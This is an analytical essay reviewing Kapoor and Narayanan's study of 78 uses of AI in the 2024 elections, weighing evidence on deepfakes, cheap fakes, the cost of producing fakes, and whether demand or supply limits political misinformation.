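# Kapoor and Narayanan's "We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes": a test of fears about AI and political misinformation

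## The fear of AI fakes in the 2024 elections and the authors' earlier forecasts

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* is an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University. They published it in December 2024 on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They examined every entry in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's public list of known uses of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) in that year's elections. They found that half of the 78 uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. They concluded that efforts to reduce political misinformation should focus on the demand for it rather than the supply.

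A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan use the word loosely in their title, since the 78 cases also include chatbots' wrong answers and campaign material openly labelled as AI-made. A cheap fake is misleading content made without AI, by cutting or slowing real footage, hiring actors, or putting a false caption on an old photograph. They use "misinformation" only for outright falsehoods, not for slanted accounts of true events. (Many writers on the subject prefer "disinformation", which usually means falsehood spread on purpose.) They sorted the cases by deceptive intent, meaning whether someone had used AI to make viewers believe something false. They use "supply" to mean the production of false content and "demand" to mean people's appetite for content that fits what they already believe.

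Kapoor and Narayanan had a stake in the result because they had twice argued in print in 2023 that the danger of AI disinformation was overblown. At the time, many researchers, institutions and voters expected a flood of it.

### The case for alarm

Kapoor and Narayanan state the fear by quoting the World Economic Forum, which called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" in *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), an article about its annual risk report. The ranking reflects the opinions of over 1,400 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders surveyed in September 2023, according to the Forum's press release, *Global Risks 2024* (2024). *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranks false information first over a two-year horizon, with an average severity of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, and ranks "adverse outcomes of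 AI technologies" 29th over the same period. Executives surveyed separately about their own countries ranked false information first in India but sixth in the United States, eleventh in the United Kingdom and eighteenth in Indonesia.

The headline measured worry, but the reasoning behind it was more substantial. The Forum's analysts held that fabrication no longer required "a niche skill set", because easy interfaces to large AI models let anyone clone a voice or make a counterfeit website. They expected overlapping campaigns to overwhelm the platforms' moderators, and propagandists to tailor falsehoods to particular recipients and send them through private channels such as WhatsApp. They thought labels would help only a little, since a video can still stir viewers who know it is synthetic. They added that a propagandist may not need a fake at all if "merely raising a question" about whether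 something is fabricated is enough. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a public figure gains by dismissing a real and damaging recording as an AI fake.

A year earlier, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had described in more detail how the damage might happen. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* examined how language models (programs that generate text by predicting the next word) would change influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts, often by states, to shift opinion in a target population. Cheaper text would draw in propagandists who could not previously afford a campaign. Operators who did not know a country's slang could produce posts that sounded local. Investigators often catch networks of fake accounts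 because the accounts post identical text, but a model can word every post differently. Operators could also use chatbots to argue with targets one at a time.

Some of this already had experimental support. Researchers had sent 7,132 US state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by students and half by the language model GPT-3. On some topics, the legislators answered both kinds at indistinguishable rates. In another experiment, propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns.

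Goldstein and colleagues also put the saving into a formula. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *r* the number a person can review in an hour, *c* the cost of generating one post by machine, and *p* the share of machine posts good enough to use. A human-written post costs *w/h*. To get one usable machine post an operator must generate and review 1/*p* of them on average, at a cost of (*c* + *w/r*)/*p*. If the operator uses an existing public model, *c* is close to nothing, and the machine is cheaper whenever

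*r/h* > 1/*p*.

If one output in five is usable, the operator saves money when a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. A reviewer who can read twenty cuts the cost to a quarter. These conditions are easy to meet, and the argument about the cost of writing seems to me hard to fault.

It doesn't, however, account for the cost of getting the posts read. Goldstein and colleagues were aware of this gap. They listed the means of dissemination and a susceptible audience among the things a propagandist needs, and concluded that measures that target only supply are "only partial solutions".

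Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in digital forensics, made the case for concern about AI-generated pictures and sound. He did so in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, an August 2024 written exchange with Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank. Farid wrote that generative AI lets people create content "with unprecedented ease and realism", and that social media lets them publish it at once to a divided and distrustful public. Even a small effect could be enough to change the result, since by his account a few tens of thousands of votes in battleground states had separated the candidates in each of the last two US national elections.

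Farid's main example was Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, which he calls presidential. Two days before the vote, Michal Šimečka, the pro-NATO candidate, led by four points. Then a fake recording spread in which Šimečka seemed to plan to rig the result, and Robert Fico won by five. Farid conceded that nobody can say how much of the nine-point swing the recording caused. Polls and results can differ for many reasons, including polling error, so the recording's effect is unknown.

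Farid thought the "more insidious" harm was general doubt, because people who know that deepfakes exist can disbelieve any visual evidence. He also pointed to falsehoods that had already taken hold. In late 2020, for example, 22% of Americans believed that Bill Gates planned to microchip people through vaccines. He meant this as a warning of what AI would add, but it also shows how far a falsehood can spread without AI, and Farid himself told readers not to focus exclusively on AI-generated falsehoods. McIsaac expected a smaller effect, noting that 60% of states had finished their primaries with no meaningful disruption from AI.

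The public leaned towards Farid's view. AP-NORC's October 2023 poll of 1,017 US adults, *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), found that 58% expected AI to increase the spread of false information in the coming presidential election, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. Only 6% expected a decrease, and a third thought it would make little difference, as Swenson and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The worry was more common among people familiar with AI tools (66%) than among the rest (51%), so ignorance does not explain it, even though more than half of those polled had heard little about AI.

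### The LLaMA post and its test

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, had predicted in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that the new models were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation". The full title of Narayanan and Kapoor's first forecast, *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), also refers to a tidal wave. LLaMA was a language model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had offered to researchers on request. About a week after the announcement, someone leaked it, and it became the most capable model that anyone could download. The leak mattered because a company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse requests for propaganda and can cut off abusers, but has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine.

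Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that much would follow. They noted that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, yet they knew of no documented case of malicious use apart from one research study. They thought it unlikely that such use had gone unreported, because other misuse was widely reported: students were cheating on homework, machine-written submissions had overrun a science-fiction magazine, and the news site CNET had published error-filled financial advice. Their explanation, which they credited to the philosopher Seth Lazar, was that the cost of producing lies is not the limiting factor in influence operations. They drew a comparison with spam, where the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. Spammers may even write unconvincing messages on purpose so that only gullible people reply.

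"We could be wrong about this," they wrote, and named Marcus as someone likely to have good counterarguments. As a test, they proposed that people should rethink the risk if, now that LLaMA was in circulation, reports of malicious misuse stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months".

A report of malicious use appeared in July 2023, when Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) described 1,140 fake Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found the network by searching for the phrase "as an ai language model", which the accounts had posted by accident when ChatGPT refused a request. The accounts used stolen selfies to look like real people, replied to and retweeted one another, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. This was malicious use in the ordinary sense, though the tool was not LLaMA and the aim was not political. Yang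 and Menczer caught careless operators, and the best available detectors of machine-written text could not tell the accounts from human ones, so a lack of reports would have been a weak test of whether misuse was happening.

In May 2024 OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had shut down five campaigns in three months, from Russia, China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel, and that none had engaged a substantial audience. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and only on the operations it had caught, but the result fits Lazar's point, since the propagandists could produce text cheaply but had few readers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) later linked a Russian network of more than 300 new websites to uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, a successor to LLaMA. Recorded Future,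 which sells threat intelligence, credits the network with considerable organic engagement.

By December 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan were using a different standard. In "We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" they wrote that they had seen no evidence of "large-scale voter persuasion" attributed to LLaMA or other language models. This is a better standard than whether anyone has misused a model, because it concerns effects. It is also much easier for a sceptic to meet, and they had failed the March 2023 test if it is taken literally.

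A note on further reading in the March post contains another forecast. Citing Goldstein and colleagues among others, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a personalised conversation can persuade far better than a single untargeted message. They thought the ability to persuade this way, rather than cheaper messages, was "probably the biggest threat from LLMs" for both disinformation and fraud.

### The distribution bottleneck

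Three months later, in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), they turned the remark about cost into a general argument. They agreed that generative AI makes false text, images and video much cheaper to produce, and that it may help a propagandist sound like a member of a foreign culture. But getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and generative AI "does nothing to reduce this cost". Cutting the cost of production to zero changes little if it is already a small part of the budget.

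They illustrated this with a hoax from the previous month. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with a claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. Experts thought AI had probably generated it, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). The stock market dipped briefly. Local authorities denied the story within 20 minutes (PolitiFact, 2023).

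Kapoor and Narayanan questioned whether the hoax had needed AI. The picture was poor, with fence bars that melted into each other. A hoaxer could have used Photoshop or an old photograph of a bombing, and one who wanted to move the market could have paid a digital artist to make something more convincing in ten minutes. The hoaxer did need a blue check, which had once confirmed an account's identity but which Twitter now sold by subscription. CNN's *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) reported that one account that posted the picture had a check and falsely claimed a link to Bloomberg News. Other verified accounts, some with hundreds of thousands of followers, shared the picture. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed Twitter for "wrecking a critical integrity feature".

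The example is persuasive about the picture, but it gives less support to the idea that distribution is the bottleneck, because distribution here took only a subscription and a plausible name. When a platform makes it that easy to reach an audience, how easily content can be made begins to matter again. AI may also help with distribution. Goldstein and colleagues had argued that varied wording helps fake accounts escape detection, and accounts that survive longer can spread more. The accounts in the botnet that Yang and Menczer found also inflated one another's engagement. Both points are still compatible with the weaker claim that easily made content does not bring an audience with it.

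*Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023), a summary on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog, sums up their argument about generative AI and disinformation as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". One reader objected that AI was moving propaganda towards one-to-one messages that can reply to the recipient, and that this was a step change. The objection is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan had written in March. A machine that can hold a separate political argument with each of a million people is hard to describe as just a cost reduction, and the June essay does not reconcile the two positions.

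Kapoor and Narayanan did think AI was worsening some abuses that don't depend on reaching many people. A fake sexual image of a real person harms that person even if few people see it, and a scam call has to reach only one person. The June essay cites an estimate that 96% of the deepfakes online in 2019 were pornographic, with women making up over 90% of the victims. Someone with Photoshop could already make such images, but AI had cut the time and money involved and made it possible to produce fake video on a laptop. Voice cloning had given criminals a new ability, to imitate a particular person in real time. One employee had sent €220,000 to a foreign account on the orders of a caller using a clone of their boss's voice, and the parents of a 39-year-old had paid 21,000 Canadian dollars to free their son from invented legal trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan also noted that powerful people were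 already dismissing damaging material as AI-generated.

Kapoor and Narayanan had no doubt that campaigns and others would deploy "many more deepfakes" in the 2024 US election. They wrote that if any reached voters, a major reason would be that YouTube, Instagram and other platforms had withdrawn protections against misinformation ahead of the vote.

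## How the 78 cases were sorted and what they showed

Kapoor and Narayanan call the low number of deepfakes found in elections worldwide "surprising on its own terms". In their essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, they say they first decided whether each use on WIRED's list was meant to deceive, then estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost without AI. Their analysis is in a public spreadsheet, *WIRED data*, which has one row for each of the 78 entries, including 24 for the United States and ten for India.

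A single case can cover one piece of material or many. One is a fake recording of the British politician Keir Starmer swearing at a staffer, while another is a wave of AI videos on TikTok before the British election.

### The test of deceptive intent

Kapoor and Narayanan marked a case as deceptive if, for example, someone had used AI to show a candidate saying words the candidate never said. They marked parody and satire as non-deceptive, along with chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions and campaign material whose makers were open about using AI. They also gave each case a purpose. Their rows add up as follows:

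| Purpose | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | 3 | 20 |
| Sowing discord or confusion | 18 | 1 |
| Voting misinformation | 11 | 0 |
| Trolling or defamation | 1 | 6 |
| Overreliance (mostly chatbot errors) | 0 | 5 |
| Financial scams | 4 | 0 |
| Hateful rhetoric | 0 | 3 |
| Propaganda | 2 | 1 |
| Education, privacy, government messaging | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 39 |

Open campaign use is the largest non-deceptive group. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, used live AI translation on the campaign trail, and the Democratic National Committee made an AI parody of a song by Lara Trump. The essay reports 19 non-deceptive campaign uses out of 22, while the spreadsheet has 20 out of 23, but both include three deceptive uses.

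Kapoor and Narayanan thought that some AI uses had improved the information available to voters. Venezuelan journalists presented news through AI avatars to avoid government retaliation for unwelcome coverage. Arizona Agenda, a local news organisation, made a deepfake of the Senate candidate Kari Lake to teach viewers how easily anyone can manipulate video. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it at meet-and-greets to read aloud what he typed.

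Other non-deceptive cases were harmful. Far-right parties in Germany and Italy used AI images in hateful campaigns, and someone made deepfake pornography of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that chatbot errors are not benign. A voter who gets a wrong answer from Microsoft's Copilot is as misinformed as one who believes a forged recording, but only the forger meant to deceive. The test therefore measures how often people used AI to lie, which is narrower than how often AI left people with false beliefs.

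The sorting also treats a good deal of persuasion as harmless. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoons made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable during his successful presidential campaign. Nobody would mistake a cartoon for a photograph, so the case counts as non-deceptive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) objects to this kind of sorting in general, arguing that a focus on hostile deception hides a much broader range of political uses of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan do call the cartoons propaganda in a note, but add that such techniques are old and that drawing the cartoons by hand would also have cost very little.

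### The correction and the thin margin

Kapoor and Narayanan originally wrote in the essay's introduction that most AI use was not deceptive. They later published a correction, because only 39 of the 78 cases, exactly half, were non-deceptive. In the correction they also gave the share without four deceptive cases that were scams, in which fake videos of politicians such as Justin Trudeau promoted financial frauds. Excluding these, 39 of 74 cases, or about 53%, were non-deceptive.

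Leaving out the scams is reasonable in an essay about political misinformation. But a majority of 39 to 35 depends on a few judgements, some of which are open to dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan marked a case headlined "Deepfake Video Falsely Shows Rahul Gandhi Being Sworn in as Prime Minister" as non-deceptive, along with a video that appeared to show a Pakistani politician belly dancing. Reclassifying those two cases as deceptive would split the 74 evenly, and reclassifying a third would reverse the majority.

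Researchers who sort material like this usually have two people do it independently, then report how often they agreed. Kapoor and Narayanan report no such check, but they published their spreadsheet, so others can do one. They also found that WIRED had listed a video as AI-generated when it showed a hired stage actor. Neither problem seriously threatens the "about half" figure. There is a separate dispute about whether the list is complete.

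### What the fakes would have cost without AI

Kapoor and Narayanan claim that no deceptive item would have cost more than "a few hundred dollars". They base this on what freelancers would charge to produce something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases. Their spreadsheet lists a voice actor at $200 to $250 an hour, a stage actor at $200, and a video editor or Photoshop expert at $50 to $60. For the Slovak recording that Farid had used as a warning, it lists a voice actor at $200 an hour and an editor at $50. A forgery that needed an hour each from an actor, a video editor and a Photoshop expert would cost about $300.

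These are advertised rates, and Kapoor and Narayanan did not try to make any of the fakes. A convincing one may take more than an hour. The prices also leave out an advantage of software, which is that a forger can work alone. A professional impersonator may refuse to forge a president's voice, or may talk about it afterwards.

The best-documented case is the Biden robocall. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of Democrats received an automated call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had hired a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, to make the recording, and Kramer's side paid him $150. Carpenter said the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 with the voice generator ElevenLabs (NBC News, *A magician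 says a Democratic operative paid him*, 2024).

Kapoor and Narayanan's spreadsheet lists a Biden voice actor at $200 an hour. AI therefore made the recording very cheap for Carpenter to produce but saved Kramer only about $50. The authorities estimated that the calls reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people, so Kramer saved at most about a cent per person. Because everyone heard the same recording, an impersonator could have made it about as well.

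The Biden robocall gives less support to Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument that distribution is the expensive part. Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024) quotes Kramer's claim that anyone could repeat the call for $500, and Kramer said it went to 5,000 people. If the $500 includes Carpenter's fee, delivery cost more than the recording, but only about seven cents a call.

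Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the robocall as evidence that existing rules cover such abuses, since the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC (2024) proposed the fine for "spoofing" (making a false number appear on the recipient's phone), an offence that does not depend on AI. The calls had seemed to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

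The outcome of the case was less reassuring. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had admitted arranging the calls but testified that they were a warning about AI. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reports that Kramer argued the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, not sanctioned by the national party. The defence added that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate there.

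In November 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters who had sued. The judge also banned any repetition of the conduct nationwide. Kramer, who had not appeared in court, refused to pay either this or the $6 million, according to the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had agreed to pay $1 million. None of the defence's arguments depended on AI, which fits the essay's thesis, but the outcome weakens the suggestion that the old rules were enough. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

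The second case Kapoor and Narayanan examine closely is a set of images that Donald Trump shared on his social network, Truth Social. The images suggested that the singer Taylor Swift had endorsed Trump and that her fans were flocking to his campaign. One post, labeled "satire," showed AI-generated women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Another fabricated image showed Swift asking people to vote for Trump, and it is unclear whether its maker used AI. Two pictures were real photographs of a Trump supporter who is also a Swift fan.

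Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that, without AI, someone could have spent about $200 to hand out T-shirts at a rally and photograph people wearing them. An editor could have added an endorsement to an existing picture of Swift. AI does seem to have been unnecessary here, and the genuine photographs in the same set support this. The images also show how much the intent test depends on how a picture is used, since one that began as satire became deceptive when a candidate presented it as evidence of support.

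### One fake or ten thousand

The saving from AI depends on how many different items a propagandist wants. At $200 for an actor and $1 for software, AI saves $199 on a single recording, however many people hear it. Now suppose that a campaign wants 10,000 different recordings, each addressing one voter by name and raising an issue that matters to that voter. With an hour of an actor's time for each, the actors cost $2 million and the software $10,000. An actor who got through 20 short scripts an hour would bring the first figure down to $100,000, which is still ten times the second. (The sum leaves out the operator's own time, most of which a program could save.)

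Most of the essay's deceptive cases resemble the single recording, but four concern networks or campaigns: an Iranian operation aimed at the US election, a campaign promoting Rwanda's president, bots supporting a Ghanaian party, and Russian bots attacking Moldova's president. The cost estimates are weakest for these four. Kapoor and Narayanan list a $99-a-year tool for generating synonyms and an editor at $9 to $24 a page for the Iranian and Rwandan operations. Editing 10,000 pages at those rates would cost between $90,000 and $240,000. They list disinformation writers at $300 a month for the Ghanaian network and an actor at $200 an hour for the Moldovan one.

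Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about cost is therefore convincing for individual forgeries but not for operations that need a large volume of varied text, where Goldstein and colleagues had expected the savings.

### How common cheap fakes were

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that propagandists often didn't use AI. One video used stage actors to accuse Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, of a hit-and-run. Another slowed down a Harris speech to make her words sound slurred. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict victory for Modi. The essay uses three comparisons to show that cheap fakes like these far outnumbered deepfakes.

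In the United States, cheap fakes outnumbered falsehoods involving AI by about seven to one, according to the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people how to judge news. In its *Experts* (2024), about 44% of more than 800 election falsehoods used material out of context, and about 6% involved AI. The Project calls only the first group cheap fakes, so including doctored images would probably have raised the ratio. Its final tally, in *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, covered 941 examples and again found AI in 6%, or about 56. In 147 cases, people asserted something false without offering any evidence. The makers of the falsehoods used Swift more often than any other celebrity.

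The essay does not name the Indian fact-checker that reviewed "an order of magnitude" more cheap fakes and conventionally edited media than deepfakes. Two organisations published figures that fit, though the ratio depends on whether old or unrelated footage counts as a cheap fake. Of 224 fact-checks by Logically Facts (2024), eight involved AI-generated items and 72 involved items edited or fabricated by other means, a ratio of nine to one. Including another 97 items of old or unrelated footage raises it to 21 to one. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, counts 12 AI items out of 258 for the fact-checking site BOOM, along with 53 doctored items and 111 old or unrelated ones. That is just over four to one without the old or unrelated items and about 14 to one with them.

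The essay's figure for Bangladesh is over 20 to one, and probably comes from a study of the January 2024 election. Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) collected 157 distinct falsehoods from four fact-checking organisations and found three deepfake videos, or 1.9%. Altered images and videos made up 43.9% of the techniques used, about 23 times the deepfake figure, though this compares a share of techniques with a share of items. The researchers suspected that there was little disinformation of any kind because the main opposition party had boycotted the vote, which made the result predictable. They also left out some fake recordings of politicians' phone calls because these had not spread widely enough for fact-checkers to take them up.

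All three ratios and the essay's own count compare numbers of items. A single AI video with ten times the audience of a typical cheap fake would reach more people than seven typical cheap fakes combined. Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure how many people saw each item or whether it changed anyone's vote. They write that AI misinformation had much less impact than feared in every country that had voted so far in 2024, but that judgement does not come from the 78 cases.

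The ratios have also changed since 2024. Bangladesh voted again in February 2026, this time with the former opposition party taking part and winning by a landslide. Dawn's *Bangladesh election* reports that 58 of 220 disinformation posts (26%) were deepfakes or other AI-generated items, or fewer than three other posts for each one made with AI. The posts came from a watchlist of 615 Facebook pages and profiles already known for disinformation and hate speech, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 1.9% of 2024, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise. DigiBanglaTech's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot* cites a similar estimate from the fact-checking organisation Dismislab, that AI generated one in three pieces of disinformation in Bangladesh in 2025.

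Some of these fakes were an older kind of forgery made with new tools. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) describes 72 cases of AI manipulation that fact-checkers had identified. Twenty of them put false quotes into "photocards", the graphics that news outlets post with their logo and a headline. Rahman and colleagues had found forgers faking photocards in 2024, when AI was rare. If the same people have just switched to AI tools, the ratio of cheap fakes to deepfakes falls without any new kind of deception, much as the essay's argument about cost would predict. Global Voices also says that the volume of fakes overwhelmed the fact-checkers, but it gives no figures for their capacity or for the total number of fakes before and after AI.

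## The argument that demand for misinformation matters more than supply

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether better technology and more skilled propagandists will eventually make AI disinformation effective, and answer, "We don't think so." They argue that people's demand for misinformation limits how much of it they take in, and that AI does not increase that demand. A rise in the number of AI fakes, like the one in Bangladesh, would therefore not by itself change their minds.

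### Why more fakes need not mean more persuasion

People look for information that fits their worldview, and some of what they find is false. A false story therefore does best among people who already agree with its general message. They are less inclined to doubt it, and some will share it knowing that it is false. People on the other side are very hard to convince, whether or not the forger used AI. Because the receptive audience needs so little convincing, a clip from a video game or footage of an unrelated event can be enough. That audience already has plenty of misinformation to look at, so each new fake competes with the old ones for the same attention. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most of the additional misinformation to reach a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of it.

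The security technologist Bruce Schneier agrees. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, Schneier (2025) writes that people share a meme or an article to show that they are on the same team, and that whether it is true matters less. He adds that this is why fact-checking doesn't work, but that claim is too strong. According to the research that Simon and Altay (2025) review in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have almost no influence on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote.

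The argument is about changing people's minds, but some falsehoods work in other ways. A story that reaches only supporters can still get them to vote. The Biden robocall didn't depend on demand for its message either, because Democrats had reason to trust Biden's voice but didn't want to be told to stay home. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the call could work only on someone who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. But American campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, so a voter could have mistaken the call for one of those.

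Kapoor and Narayanan think the claim applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the leading parties can reach voters about equally well and people already have all the misinformation they want. Where one party has far more reach than its rivals, some demand may be unmet, and more misinformation could find a new audience. They still cite examples from beyond close races, writing that people in India used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading falsehoods, and that the main effect of AI in Indonesia was to soften Prabowo's image. These examples describe what people made with AI, and don't show that voters' demand for misinformation was already met. The argument also leaves out appeals like Prabowo's likeable cartoons, which a campaign uses to win over people who don't yet support its candidate.

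### Evidence from campaigns

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, give the fullest defence of the same position. They argue that AI-made misinformation can affect an election only if someone makes it, voters see it, and it persuades them. They accept that people will make it, and even assume for the sake of argument that people will use AI only to produce falsehoods. They think the main obstacle is getting voters to see it. If a million views are available and the number of fakes grows tenfold, each fake gets a tenth of the audience it had before. The total effect stays the same unless people start giving falsehoods a larger share of their attention. More supply therefore matters only where demand is unmet or falsehoods are scarce, and Simon and Altay think neither is true of the internet. They accept that AI content could have a stronger impact where few other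 messages circulate.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* includes some figures on what people saw, which Kapoor and Narayanan's count of cases does not measure. Researchers in India examined two million WhatsApp messages. Of the 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen, or about 1%, contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined.

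For the third step, Simon and Altay rely largely on field experiments, in which researchers change what real voters see or hear and measure the result. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments in the United States and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. Their own nine experiments gave the same average. They found persuasive effects only when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters, or when a campaign contacted people long before the election and measured the effect immediately. The effect of early contact later faded.

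Research on social media advertising has produced similar results. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. They also found that most presidential ads went to the parties' own supporters, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about who receives political messages.

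An effect too small to detect can still matter in a close race. The Cato Institute's *Did Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram Affect the 2020 US Election?*, a summary of the same research, puts the upper limit of the effect at 30 net votes per $1,000 of extra spending. If that held at a larger scale, $1 million would bring in up to 30,000 votes, about the size of the margins that worried Farid. The true figure may be close to zero, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide the result in a state.

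In another experiment from 2020, a campaign spent eight months showing 1.7 million persuadable voters ads for Biden and against Trump, an average of 754 each. Average turnout did not change detectably, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues confirmed these results in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (2025) and, with a different statistical method, also found a significant effect on average turnout. Simon and Altay call the impact minimal, and for so many ads it is. But the ads seem to have brought out some people who already leaned towards Biden, so a message can have an effect even if it only reaches people who agree with it.

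None of these experiments tested a chatbot that can answer a voter's objections. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, and cite experiments in which such conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories. They point out that researchers paid the participants, and that a campaign would struggle to get voters to sit through such a conversation. They conclude that the evidence from 2024 rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections, but not subtler ones. They confine their argument to democracies.

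### Law and reputation as the restraint

Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and colleagues agree that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than expected in 2024, but they explicitly reject Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation. They argue that people's fear of the law and of damage to their reputations did more to limit deepfakes than cost, distribution or saturated demand. Their paper, *Generative Propaganda*, draws on 55 interviews with 72 people. In Taiwan, around the election of January 2024, they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who work against propaganda. In India, in the weeks after the vote, they also spoke to influencers, political consultants and other people who produce online content.

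Some of the Indian creators described these fears. One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said the industry is very small and he would get no more work if people found out he was doing something shady. Taiwan has gone further and made sharing deepfakes of candidates a crime punishable by prison.

Daepp and colleagues also stress social context, meaning what an audience already knows. When a video appeared to show an American politician supporting a Taiwanese party, Eve Chiu, head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew it was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry.

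One of their examples helps separate cost from the fear of being caught. Indian fact-checkers noticed that people used ElevenLabs less for voice clones after the company began charging $1 a month. A political campaign can easily afford that, but paying links the account to an identifiable person. Even a small fee can put off casual users, though, so the example isn't conclusive.

The disagreement about distribution is smaller than Daepp and colleagues suggest. They found that campaigns could get around the platforms' limits by hiring influencers, messaging voters on encrypted apps, or paying content farms, which build large online audiences and sell access to them. But a market where campaigns pay for reach is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that reaching people is the expensive part.

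The tasks that AI made easier pose a stronger challenge to the demand argument. An Indian influencer said that people trying to get a hashtag trending use ChatGPT to vary the captions and avoid detection, a tactic that Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen. A political consultant from northern India could now work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him. In Taiwan, investigators had long identified influence operations by mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified characters into Taiwan's traditional ones, and AI helps propagandists avoid such mistakes. Content farms were also moving from text to video, which is harder for fact-checkers to trace.

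Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers disable a website by flooding it with requests. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra misinformation does little harm because it competes for the same attention. Tang saw that competition as the harm, because propaganda can crowd out other discussion just before an election without convincing anyone.

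Daepp and colleagues rely on what people told them, and creators who talk to researchers have a reason to sound scrupulous. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so what they report about foreign operators there is second-hand. This matters because they say law and reputation do little to restrain foreign or anonymous operators.

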